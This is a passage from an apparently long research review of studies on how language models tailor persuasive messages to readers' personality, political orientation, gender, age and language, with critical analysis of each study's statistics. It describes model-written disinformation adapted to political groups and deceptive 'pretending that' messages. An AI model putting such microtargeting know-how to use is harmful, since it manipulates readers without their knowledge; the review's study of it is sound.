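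The results for neuroticism are the best supported. If all 19 models went through the regression, a threshold of .05 would produce about one false positive per link, far fewer than the nine and six models found here. But the two links are not independent, because LIWC also counts anxiety words as negative emotion. Chance doesn't easily explain the five models for achievement either. The openness results could well be chance, since 19 models would produce two or more false positives about a quarter of the time, and at least one more than half the time. These odds slightly understate the role of chance, because the researchers used the same messages to choose the links and to test them, and models from one company tend to resemble each other.

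Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in cognitive words. The models may not understand what appeals to open-minded people, or they may have learned to write for them in a more intuitive and abstract way. The drop could also be due to chance, or to extra cognitive words in the messages for people low in openness. A model may urge someone described as closed to new experience to think again and consider another view, and LIWC would count those words as cognitive.

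The prompts for a medium level of neuroticism could have shown whether the models added anxiety words for neurotic readers or removed them for calm ones. The researchers left the medium results out of the table because, in every case they examined, these matched either the low or the high results, but they don't report which. A match with the low results would mean the models were adding anxiety words, and a match with the high results would mean they were removing them. Only adding them fits the paper's warning that models may harm neurotic people's health by exposing them to negative language.

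The abstract states that "only one model adapts language for neuroticism", but it also reports that models use more anxiety-related words for this trait. The paper's table lists nine models that adapt their use of anxiety words and six that adapt their use of negative emotion words. Adaptation for neuroticism is the best-supported result in the study, and someone who read only the abstract would conclude the opposite. The mistake seems to come from a later remark that GPT-4 Turbo was the only OpenAI model to outperform the others on this trait.

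The paper's claims about companies need similar care. It describes Anthropic's models as excelling at language that is effective with open people, and Alibaba's as good at persuading conscientious ones. Both claims are based on counts of expected links in a handful of models, with four possible links for openness and three for conscientiousness. Some other differences between companies are general habits unrelated to the reader. For example, Anthropic's models used the most words of negative emotion and conflict overall, and Mistral's used slightly more social referents.

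### What the missing links mean

These results don't rule out that models adapt to extraverted or agreeable readers. Each model wrote at most 40 messages for each level of each trait, spread over five subjects with different vocabularies. Almost any argument addressed to a person also uses "you" and "we" often, which leaves little room for extraversion to affect the count of social referents.

Every "high" prompt has a counterpart that differs only in the word "low", so the researchers could have removed much of this variation by subtracting one message's score from the other's and averaging the differences. Instead, they compared the overall averages, which leaves in the variation between subjects and hides small effects. With the printed standard error for anxiety, a typical model's difference had to be about 0.24 points to count as significant, which is more than half of the average the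 paper reports.

Some answers brief the user instead of addressing the reader, which adds more noise. The template's clumsy grammar may also cause some of the variation, because it is unclear whether the user or the other person answers "yes". Llama 3 8B wrote to one reader that they "share a common ground" on legal gay marriage, and then argued against it.

The researchers also can't tell whether the changes have anything to do with persuasion, because they never asked a model to write something neutral for a neurotic reader, such as directions to a station. If the model used more anxious words there too, the mention of neuroticism would be the cause, and the model might simply be echoing vocabulary associated with that word. To isolate the effect of persuasion, a researcher would measure how wording differs between persuasive messages for readers high and low in a trait, then subtract the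 same difference in neutral messages.

In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 290 life stories based on personality profiles, with no aim of persuading anyone. The profiles used HEXACO, a six-trait model in which Emotionality roughly takes the place of neuroticism. Stories based on profiles high in Emotionality contained more vulnerability (r = .74) and more emotional intensity (r = .58). Warmth rose with agreeableness (r = .58) and agency with extraversion (r = .49). These results show that a personality profile can greatly change the emotional content of a text even when the model isn't trying to persuade. The comparison with tailored messages is imperfect because the model was writing as the person rather than to them.

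In the life stories, warmth and agency also varied clearly with the two traits for which the 2024 audit found nothing, which suggests that word counts missed some effects of personality. These features came from a rubric for the content of the text, whereas structural features such as total word count and sentence length hardly varied with personality. The researchers tested 34 features against six traits and used a Bonferroni correction to limit chance findings, dividing the usual significance threshold of .05 by the 204 tests. Fifty-five results remained significant.

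### Later audits by personality

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, had a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, rewrite fact-checks for different personalities. They started with 933 false claims and the short verdicts that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, had published on them. They divided each Big Five trait into high and low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles, and asked the model to rewrite every verdict for each profile, changing the tone, emotional appeal and emphasis but not the facts.

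Three models, each playing a person with one of the 32 profiles, rated how persuasive the verdicts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers did not count words. On average, all three models rated verdicts written for their own profile higher than those written for another. They also rated verdicts higher when the intended profile differed from their own in one trait rather than several. This indicates that the rewrites contain recognisable traces of the intended personality. However, two of the judges were Qwen models, and one of those had written the texts. The third, Llama 3, showed the weakest preference for verdicts written for its own profile.

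The judges preferred any rewrite to Full Fact's original verdict by a much wider margin than they preferred matched rewrites to mismatched ones. For Llama 3, the t-statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) was 93 for matched verdicts against generic ones and 91 for mismatched against generic, but only 15 for matched against mismatched. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the rewriting itself. Dell'Oglio and colleagues mention that language models tend to favour text written by AI, and argue that this can't distort their results because AI wrote all the tailored versions. That is true of comparisons between two tailored versions, but not of comparisons with the generic verdicts, which the fact-checkers wrote. The rewrites could also be much longer than the originals. One 30-word verdict became 64 words in the version for an extraverted, agreeable, unconscientious,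 calm and closed reader.

That verdict concerns a false claim that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said he didn't need the Covid vaccine because he was healthy. The researchers print all 32 versions. Five of the eight versions for extraverted, antagonistic readers use phrases like "Look, here's the deal" or "Let's get this straight", and none of the other 24 do. The phrase "out of context" (with or without hyphens) appears in ten of the 16 versions for antagonistic readers and in two of the 16 for agreeable ones. "Thoughtful" appears in five versions for agreeable readers and one for antagonistic readers.

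These counts come from a single claim, and anyone who searches 32 texts will find some word that happens to divide them. Still, they suggest a difference for the two traits that showed none in 2024, and the word lists chosen for those traits would not clearly register any of these phrases. Neuroticism shows the reverse, as none of the 16 versions for neurotic readers contains "worry", "fear" or "afraid". A brief correction of a misquotation gives a model less reason to use frightening language than an argument about climate change does, so the link between neuroticism and anxious words may depend heavily on the task.

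Extraversion also made a difference in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), which used language models to simulate the customers of a conversational recommender system. Emotional appeals were the most common strategy for every personality. Social proof worked particularly well with extraverted customers, and only conscientious customers favoured logic and credibility. A count of social words may well miss the type of appeal, which is a rhetorical feature. But the models playing extraverts may only have reproduced descriptions of extraverts in their training data.

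### Messages for a political orientation

The largest audit of tailoring to readers' beliefs concerns false news. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, to turn 324 false stories into news articles adapted to a reader's country, generation and political orientation. One article about deaths after Covid vaccination, written for an older right-wing American, described the victims as "patriotic, hard-working citizens" and introduced a retired Marine from Texas.

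Unlike the 2024 audit, this one has a generic baseline: the models also wrote each story for no particular reader. Leite and colleagues used a classifier to count the persuasion techniques in each text, and LIWC to compare the English texts. The LIWC figures below are Cohen's d, the difference from the generic articles in standard deviations. They report only the five largest differences for each group, so the difference for any unlisted feature is no larger than the smallest one listed.

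| Reader | Persuasion techniques per text | Affiliation ("we", "community") | Ethnicity ("American", "Christian") | Social referents ("citizen", "feminist") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | 3.01 | – | – | – |
| Far left | 4.44 | 0.63 | 0.47 | at most 0.46 |
| Left | 4.22 | 0.55 | 0.48 | at most 0.39 |
| Centrist | 3.93 | 0.41 | 0.52 | at most 0.35 |
| Right | 4.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Far right | 4.51 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

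If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.77 means that an article for a far-right reader would contain a larger share of affiliation words than a generic one about 71% of the time. For a centrist reader, the figure would be about 61%.

Much of the change is the same for every political group. Articles written for each group use words like "we" and "community" more than the generic articles do, and contain at least 30% more persuasion techniques. Politics can't explain all of this increase, because each prompt also named a country and a generation. Only the differences between political groups reflect politics. Persuasion techniques and affiliation words are most common in articles for the two political extremes, and ethnicity words become more common from left to right. Comparing messages for people high and low in a trait, as the personality audit does, would miss any change that both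 kinds of message share.

Leite and colleagues infer that the models understand that people with extreme views are more open to manipulation, but the figures could also have another explanation. Political writing from the extremes is often more heated, and a model asked to write for such readers may be imitating what they usually read.

The researchers also say that moral language distinguishes the articles for the far left, where it ranked fifth with a d of 0.46. But the fifth feature for the far right has a d of 0.53, so moral language could be just as common there and still not make the list. The claim about social referents is safer for the far right, because its d of 0.63 is well above the far left's upper limit. The claim is not safer for the ordinary right, which has a d of 0.47.

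All these figures cover only the articles that another model, Qwen, judged to be personalised, which makes the differences larger. The share of articles that Qwen judged to fit the reader's politics ranged from 36.5% for Llama and Vicuna to 89.3% for Grok. Even people find such judgements difficult; two annotators of the English articles agreed on political fit 66% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26.

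None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026. The political one used models available in December 2024, and Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model that anyone can download. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses LIWC, but to profile readers from their own writing. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 word counts on current models or published a similar audit of messages written for readers with different moral values.

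## Audits of messages written for a gender, an age group or a language

People who ask a model for help with a message may well mention that the reader is a sister or a pensioner, or ask for the message in German, but they seldom know how the reader scores on a personality trait such as neuroticism. Two audits published in January 2026 tested how models respond to gender, age and language. Pauli and colleagues varied the recipient's gender and the language of the reply, and Islam varied gender and age.

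### Messages and arguments for women and men

Pauli and colleagues gave 13 models their 150 pairs of requests for personal messages, and asked for answers of two or three sentences. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and several versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Most recipients were friends, neighbours, siblings, partners, roommates, bosses and teachers. The 150 pairs of requests for political arguments covered both sides of each issue. Only ten models produced enough arguments to analyse, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 often refused.

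The same broad pattern appeared in every model. Text for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, friendly and communal, with more appeals to emotion and more focus on the relationship. Text for men tended to be more direct and agentic, with more reasoning and more focus on getting something done.

The difference can be slight, as in some of Llama 3.3's messages. When the model wrote to a female friend asking for a charity donation, it said the sender would be "forever grateful" and praised her "generosity and compassion". The message to a male friend called him "someone I respect" and described a donation as "a powerful way" to make an impact. In a request to hold class outdoors, the model wrote to a female teacher that it would be "a breath of fresh air, literally", while the message to a male teacher called him "sir" and said the class could connect theory with real-world observations.

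In the political arguments, Llama gave women and men different reasons, and neither version included the other's main argument. When arguing against a carbon tax, it told women about the cost of groceries and transport for single mothers and poor families, and told men about job losses in male-dominated industries. When arguing for a lower voting age, it told women that the change would give girls a say in education and reproductive rights, and told men that many 16-year-olds already work and pay taxes.

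Simple word counts for Llama point the same way:

| Word | Times in text for women | Times in text for men |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear" (messages) | 12 | 1 |
| "Hey" (messages) | 16 | 32 |
| "Empower" (messages) | 9 | 0 |
| "Family" (arguments) | 62 | 32 |
| "Child" (arguments) | 31 | 4 |
| "Freedom" (arguments) | 14 | 35 |
| "Innovation" (arguments) | 2 | 27 |

These words show the largest differences, so they exaggerate the typical one. The comparison also isn't adjusted for the length of the texts, though length can't explain differences in both directions.

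The size of the gap varied between models. In messages, GPT-5's total gap across the 19 categories was significantly larger than that of GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company. Pauli and colleagues checked whether differences in text length could explain the variation. The correlation between a model's average length and the size of its gap was 0.12 for messages and 0.43 for arguments. The correlation for arguments was not significant, but with ten models it would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so length could still account for some of the variation between models in the arguments.

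The two sets of prompts also differ in how directly they call for tailoring. The requests for arguments name a "female audience" or a "male audience" as the target, which is a plain instruction to tailor. The requests for messages only mention "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". But people don't usually specify a coworker's gender when asking to swap lunch shifts, so a model might reasonably treat the detail as a hint to tailor. The instruction to act as a skilled rhetorician is a similar hint. Pauli and colleagues didn't test subtler cues, such as a first name or a pronoun, which are probably how most users reveal a recipient's gender.

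Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) ran an older, simpler audit that included the generic baseline Pauli and colleagues lack. In *Towards Equitable AI*, they had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 16 groups and 100 for "any individual". One general slogan was "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" One for men promised savings "man-style", and one for women began "Savings made beautiful" and mentioned empowerment.

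Yilmaz and Ashqar counted words from four lists, covering empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation. The slogans for women, younger people, low earners and people with less education differed most from the general slogans. This suggests that a model's default wording may suit some groups better than others. But the word lists are crude (the personalisation list includes "home", "start" and "growth"), and a slogan leaves much less room to vary the wording than a letter to a friend does.

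### Climate messages for women and men

Islam asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write 50-word messages in favour of either fossil fuels or clean energy. In the smaller of two experiments, the prompts specified only the reader's gender, one of four age groups and the position to argue for, so each model wrote 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 messages, for a total of 48. The larger experiment also specified one of five regions of the United States and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. There were five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy, so each model wrote 2 × 4 × 5 × 11 = 440 messages, for a total of 1,320.

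The table gives the average scores in the larger experiment, with women first and men second. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the .05 level.

| Model | Certainty | Agency | Commands per message | Persuasion Bias Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 / −0.06* | 0.42 / 0.60* | 2.35 / 2.20 | 0.33 / 0.56* |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 / −0.18* | 0.66 / 0.50 | 2.17 / 2.10 | −0.01 / 0.12* |
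| Mistral Large | −0.26 / −0.14* | 0.34 / 0.30 | 2.30 / 2.10* | 0.17 / 0.23 |

Certainty is the only measure on which all three models write significantly differently for men and women, with more hedging for women. The index, which combines the other three columns, is significantly higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama but not in Mistral. Agency is higher for men only in GPT-4o. All three models gave women slightly more commands, although only Mistral's difference is significant. Islam concludes that messages to men are more assertive, but some readers might consider commands assertive too.

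The certainty gap is also small. Most of these messages contain few hedges or certainty markers. A message with neither scores 0, and a message whose only such word is a hedge scores −1. GPT-4o's gap of 0.12 would therefore arise if one in eight messages to women contained a single hedge that the matching message to men lacked.

Islam counts "can" as a hedge, which makes the certainty gap harder to interpret. If models say "together, we can" more often to women, the gap may partly reflect the communal pattern that Pauli and colleagues found. Recounting the hedges without "can" would show how much of the gap remains.

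Llama wrote significantly more formally to women than to men, while the differences for GPT-4o and Mistral could be due to chance. Emotional tone differed more clearly in some cases. In Llama's messages about future generations, the classifier's average score for "caring" was 0.31 in messages to women and 0.15 in messages to men. The score was also nearly twice as high for women in Llama's messages supporting climate policy.

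The smaller experiment compared how often words from nine lists appeared in messages to men and to women. Agentic words were more common in messages to men for all three models, with odds ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Words about home and family were more common in messages to women, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44. Only Llama used communal words more often in messages to women.

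The first two results agree with Pauli and colleagues, but they come from very few words. Mistral's ratios are consistent with 32 listed words for men and 36 for women, including eight agentic words for men and two for women. If those counts are right, its seemingly large ratio of 3.58 for professional words comes from two words for men and none for women.

### Messages for different ages

Islam reports that all three models used warmer words for older readers. The odds ratios for people aged 65 and over were 6.27 for GPT-4o, 6.31 for Llama and 3.41 for Mistral. Islam describes these as the highest of any age group, but the paper's table lists higher ratios of 12.12, 10.47 and 6.99 for people aged 45 to 64. These figures come from the smaller experiment, in which each model wrote only four messages per age group. The ratios also don't seem to follow the formula given for them.

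The list of warm words is also a problem because it includes "support", "safe" and "secure", which are hard to avoid in a message about energy policy. The prompt itself defines one position as "supporting oil and gas industries". One of GPT-4o's messages urging older men to support fossil fuels is about heating bills and jobs, but it contains "supporting", "secure" and "support", which all count as warm words under the published list.

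The larger experiment is better evidence. Llama wrote 20 messages about the economy for each age group. Their average score for "caring" was 0.41 for readers over 65 and 0.26 for readers aged 18 to 24, while their average score for "optimism" was 0.17 for the older group and 0.27 for the younger. Formality differed more consistently than emotion. All three models wrote less formally to young adults than to anyone else. The difference was 0.05 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.09 to 0.15 for Mistral, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's differences look larger, but the printed figures contradict one another.

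The scores in the paper's appendix don't support another claim in its conclusion, that messages to younger people are more assertive and less hedged. The index was highest for readers aged 45 to 64 in GPT-4o and Llama, and for those over 65 in Mistral. Llama's messages to the youngest readers were among its most hedged, while GPT-4o and Mistral scored higher on certainty for readers aged 25 to 44 than for the youngest group. Agency didn't follow a consistent age pattern either. Llama gave readers aged 45 to 64 more agency than those over 65 (0.86 against 0.31), and Mistral did the reverse (0.24 against 0.59).

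### Does context amplify the differences?

Islam claims that adding a theme and a region "systematically" amplifies the differences between groups. If so, real campaigns, which supply plenty of context, would produce more stereotyped text than a bare laboratory prompt. But Islam did not measure the two experiments in the same way. The smaller one, which left out this context, has no scores for formality, emotion, certainty or agency, because Islam considered 16 messages per model too few for an analysis of style or persuasion. Without those scores, there is no way to tell whether adding context widened the certainty gap.

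Islam again used different methods to analyze vocabulary in the two experiments. The smaller one compared whole categories of words, while the larger one listed the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each group and tested what those words were associated with. A list of the ten most typical words will always show a contrast, even between two piles of messages divided at random, because it contains only the extremes.

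A fair test would apply the same measure to prompts with and without context. Since models vary their answers, Islam could have run each of the 16 basic prompts about 27 times to get roughly as many messages as the larger experiment has, then calculated the difference between messages for women and men in each set and compared the two. Context might well increase the gap, but it might also reduce it, because a model told to write about patriotism in the Midwest can rely less on the reader's gender for ideas.

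### Honest and deceptive senders

Pauli and colleagues also used their method to test whether the sender's motive affects the wording. They added a reason to each request for a message, introduced by "because" or "pretending that". For example, the user wanted a friend to come on a hiking trip, either "because" the user wanted to spend time together outdoors or while "pretending that" this was so. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the deceptive requests, so the researchers left that model out.

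The motive made no difference to some models' messages. Across the other models, the deceptive messages were more emotional and playful, and the honest ones were more formal. Motive had a weaker effect than gender, at least for Llama 3.3. The judge found no difference in any category for 23% of Llama's pairs of honest and deceptive messages, compared with 6% of its pairs of messages for women and men.

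One possible explanation is that models have learned how manipulative people write. A more mundane one is that the phrase "pretending that" makes the reason part of the task. A model asked to feign a wish for company has to put that wish into the message, while a model told the reason in passing can leave it out. Comparing only messages that mention the reason would help distinguish between these explanations.

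### The gender gap in 16 languages

To see whether the gender pattern depends on English, Pauli and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write the messages in 15 more languages, including Chinese, Danish, Khmer, Turkish and Uzbek. Where a category differed significantly between messages for women and messages for men, the difference generally went in the same direction in every language. The gap was significantly larger in Chinese than in any other language except English.

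The researchers had chosen languages that are each spoken mainly in one country, so that they could compare each gap with the country's rank on the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index. The countries ranged from Denmark, ranked first for equality, to Cambodia, ranked 136th. The researchers found no correlation, which counts against the idea that a model absorbs more stereotyped language from less equal societies. However, with only 15 languages, a correlation would have to be above about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weaker relationship.

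The prompts limit the conclusion further. The researchers wrote every request in English and only told the model to answer in another language, which avoids translation errors in the prompts. But the model may have applied English writing habits to Danish or Khmer, which would produce much the same pattern in every language, whatever local writers do. A Danish user would normally write the request in Danish.

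The language did affect the general style. When Pauli and colleagues compared the same messages across languages, the judge rated the Japanese and German ones as more formal and polite than the English ones, and the Japanese ones as more polite than the German ones. The English messages scored higher in most other categories. These comparisons again come from a single model, and the judge used English instructions and categories that are mostly Western in origin.

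### Writing in a language and writing as a native speaker

A study of eight models shows that the way a user brings in a language matters. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from a public forum about interpersonal problems, covering work, friends, relationships and family. They tested 12 languages besides English on models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared two ways of getting advice suited to speakers of, say, Korean:

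- The model received the question in Korean and answered in Korean, and then translated its answer into English.
- The model received the question in English with the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker", and answered in English.

One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". The answer GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship, not to attack him. The answer it wrote as a Korean speaker suggested telling him to take responsibility, and warned that otherwise "we're not solving anything".

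Across all the languages, the persona answers contained more words about belonging, helping and other people, and had a more positive tone. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated them as less attentive to the other person's feelings, less emotionally expressive, less formal and less concrete. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a second judge on a smaller sample, gave ratings in the same direction on all four qualities. The ratings suggest that the persona added more warm vocabulary than actual warmth, a difference that word counts alone would have missed.

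The recommendations also changed. In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise.

| Recommended action | Original English question | Answering as a native speaker | Question in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
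| Take a less direct approach | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

The models behaved much as they did in English when they were given the persona. Posing the question in the other language moved them further towards the indirect approach. Translating the answers can't explain this difference, because the models only had to give a label, but it could have affected the style ratings. Won and Hu got similar results when they repeated their analysis using only well-translated questions, but this doesn't rule out changes of tone when the models translated their answers.

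Advice resembles persuasion in that it aims to influence what somebody does, and much of the advice in this study is about influencing a third person. One user wanted to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced, and a good answer is close to a persuasive message. But the user has asked for guidance, and the model has no particular outcome to bring about. The persona also describes the adviser, while tailoring depends on a description of the reader. The study therefore can't show how a model would try to persuade a Korean reader.

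It does bear on the language experiment by Pauli and colleagues, which differs from both of these methods because it combined English prompts with foreign-language answers. If a model's recommendations depend on the language of the question, its treatment of women and men might too. Won and Hu also caution that their results describe models, not how real Koreans or Germans give advice. Nobody compared either kind of answer with what native speakers would write.

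### Stereotype or useful adaptation?

The audits agree that a model's wording depends on the reader's gender, and they disagree less than one might expect about how it changes. The implications are more contested. Pauli and colleagues accept that personalisation may be desirable in many settings, but warn that stereotyped differences could reinforce traditional gender roles. Islam is also concerned that targeted messages will amplify stereotypes.

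However, good writers have always adapted to their readers, and treating everybody identically also has drawbacks. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), a study of chatbot recommendations, points out that a supposedly neutral answer tends to suit people who match society's default assumptions. If a model ignores identity when it matters to a user's goals, people who don't match those assumptions get worse service.

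That study proposes that a model should take identity into account only when the user wants it to. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, adopt a strict version of this rule for models that respond to speech. Their test counts adaptation as desirable only after an explicit request. They note that some existing tests reward a model for adapting to a speaker's gender without being asked, while others treat much the same behaviour as stereotyping and penalise it.

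By that standard, much of what the two audits found would be acceptable. Islam, and Pauli and colleagues in their requests for political arguments, openly asked for a message aimed at women or men. Only the personal messages, where gender comes up in passing, would clearly be a problem. But the standard was designed for people who ask about themselves. In persuasion, the sender makes the request and someone else reads the result. A woman who receives an argument about grocery bills didn't ask for the version for women and probably doesn't know there is one for men.

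A request to tailor a message also leaves open how to tailor it. Ambilduke and colleagues found it hard to separate legitimate adaptation to gender from stereotyping when they tried to write a test for it. They settled on health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, and on choices between products such as men's and women's razors. Emphasizing careers for brothers and quality time for sisters would not count as legitimate adaptation under this test. For age, they tested only the difference between children and adults, because any special treatment of elderly people would have required assumptions about their abilities.

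When Ambilduke and colleagues stated the speaker's age or gender in text, the eight speech models they tested became better at personalising when asked, but they also made more stereotyped choices when the information was irrelevant.

People disagree about when tailoring is acceptable. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 Americans whether automatic reply suggestions, like those in email programs, should change if a message contains a particular name, a dialect or an informal style. Supporters of adaptation mentioned social norms, cultural differences and the way people naturally match each other's language. Opponents worried about false assumptions or thought the software couldn't do it well. More people favoured adapting to style than to names. Opinions on dialect were polarised, and the 14 participants who said they spoke African American English were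 more open to adaptation than the others.

Participants who agreed on a principle could still have opposite preferences. They agreed that replies to a parent should follow social norms, but one thought informality might offend a father, and another thought slang was fine within a family. Lucy and colleagues write that what some people see as a norm, others may recognise as a stereotype. The study covered brief, non-persuasive replies from older systems, but people would presumably disagree in the same way about "Hey bro" in a persuasive message.

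The case for adaptation rests largely on the claim that readers prefer it, which the evidence that Pauli and colleagues cite can't establish. They compare their results with research claiming that women are taught to speak more politely and emotionally, and men more assertively. How people are taught to speak doesn't show how they want to be addressed. A woman who writes warmly to her colleagues may still want a plain request when somebody asks her to swap shifts.

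A group's average preference would also be a poor guide to its individual members. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men preferred the warmer of two messages. With equal numbers of each, sending the warm version to women and the direct one to men would suit 60% of readers, compared with 50% if everybody got the same message. The sender would gain, but because of their gender, 40% of readers would still get the version they like less. Tailoring the message to a description of the individual reader might do better.

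Even a strong preference for tailored messages would not settle whether the tailoring is harmful. Someone might enjoy a message that appeals to family and still be worse off if every message they receive does so. The concern about gender roles is partly about the cumulative effect of many such messages, most of them harmless individually. It is also that men and women who read Llama's arguments on the carbon tax would learn about different consequences of the same policy, and both could be satisfied with what they read.

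Neither audit measured how readers react. Researchers could test this by showing women and men both versions of each message without saying whom each was written for. If each group were more persuaded by the version written for it, the differences in wording would reflect a real difference between the groups. If both groups were more persuaded by the same version, the differences would lack that justification, and one group would be getting weaker messages.

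## Experiments with single messages

In the simplest tests of whether tailoring works, participants read a short text, such as an advertisement or a political argument, and then rate it, give an opinion or decide what to do with some money. Several teams have run such experiments with model-written text since 2024. Their conclusions differ, partly because they compared the tailored message with different alternatives.

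Let T, G and M be the average responses to tailored, generic and mismatched messages. The tailoring gain, T − G, is what a sender gains by writing for the reader instead of for everybody. The mismatch penalty, G − M, is what a sender loses by writing for the wrong kind of reader. An experiment that compares tailored with mismatched messages measures the sum of the two:

T − M = (T − G) + (G − M)

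A positive result could therefore come entirely from the penalty, in which case sending everyone the generic message would work just as well.

### The first experiments

In 2024, Sandra Matz, who led the research on Facebook advertisements described earlier, and other colleagues published seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote short advertisements and appeals from one-line prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement aimed at someone extraverted and enthusiastic.

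In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for each end of a personality trait, and rated on an 11-point scale which was more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the extraverted version, with each standard deviation of extraversion shifting preference by 0.40 standard deviations. The shift was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness made no significant difference. Across all seven experiments, which also covered trainers, exercise and climate policy, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant.

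A side-by-side comparison makes differences in wording easy to notice. In the sixth experiment, 320 people saw only one version of each message. Matching the message to the reader still raised their ratings of it, but had no clear effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician.

Only the seventh experiment included generic advertisements. Its 297 participants had taken part in earlier ones, so the researchers already knew their personalities. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both tailored to the trait on which that person was furthest from average. People who first saw the tailored Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and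 neither was significant.

The evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive therefore comes from 297 of the 1,788 people and one of two products. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, a paper by other researchers, says the seven experiments show that tailored messages consistently beat generic ones on consumer, political and health topics, but the political and health experiments included no generic messages.

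### Political advertisements matched to openness

Four experiments in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* have the same limitation. The researchers started with ten real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the United Kingdom. A program predicted how strongly each text would appeal to open people, and participants filled in a questionnaire about their own openness. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and took the distance between them:

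mismatch = |openness of the person − openness of the advertisement|

Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was, from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 in the first experiment, with 440 people, and by 0.08 in the second, with about 800.

The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in openness. They tested each model's versions on about 800 people. The effect of mismatch fell to 0.01 for GPT-3, which was not quite significant (p = .057), and to a significant 0.03 for ChatGPT.

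Deliberate tailoring had less effect than the accidental variation among real advertisements, possibly because real advertisements also differ in subject and party. Open people tend to lean left, so part of the effect found with real advertisements may be political agreement. Comparing two versions of one advertisement removes much of this problem because both have the same subject.

GPT-3 also hardly tailored its text. The program scored its high- and low-openness versions only 0.07 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because ChatGPT's prompt included an extra instruction to make the advertisement slightly more persuasive to the target group.

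The paper's abstract says that tailored advertisements are more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but the experiments compared better-matched advertisements with worse-matched ones. The researchers estimate from a simulation that removing a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. The simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of an advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, so someone who rates it 3.1 instead of 2.9 is counted even though they may not have changed their mind or their vote.

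### A null result on political attitudes

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured people's opinions of a policy rather than of a message. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, gender, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 received between one and nine of these facts about each person in the tailored group and wrote them a 200-word argument on the spot, with instructions not to reveal the facts. People in the mismatched group read an argument based on incorrect facts. Another group read a generic argument, and a control group read nothing.

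Everyone then answered five questions about the policy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of argument raised support above the control group's level.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
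| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailoring gain was 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37 points, and the mismatch penalty was 6.20 − 3.12 = 3.08 points. Only the penalty was significant (p = .016). On China and NATO, the generic argument was significantly better than the tailored one. Without generic arguments, the experiment would have shown only that tailored text beat mismatched text by 1.71 points, the sum of the gain and the penalty, but not significantly.

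The p-value for the gain, .226, implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so a gain of more than about a point is unlikely for this model and prompt. Support rose by 0.13 points with each additional fact about the reader, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups believe. Or it may represent a group's typical opinion accurately but treat every member as typical, which produces stereotyped and off-putting messages. The tailoring may also have been too slight to matter. Participants who read a tailored argument were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say that the argument they read would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

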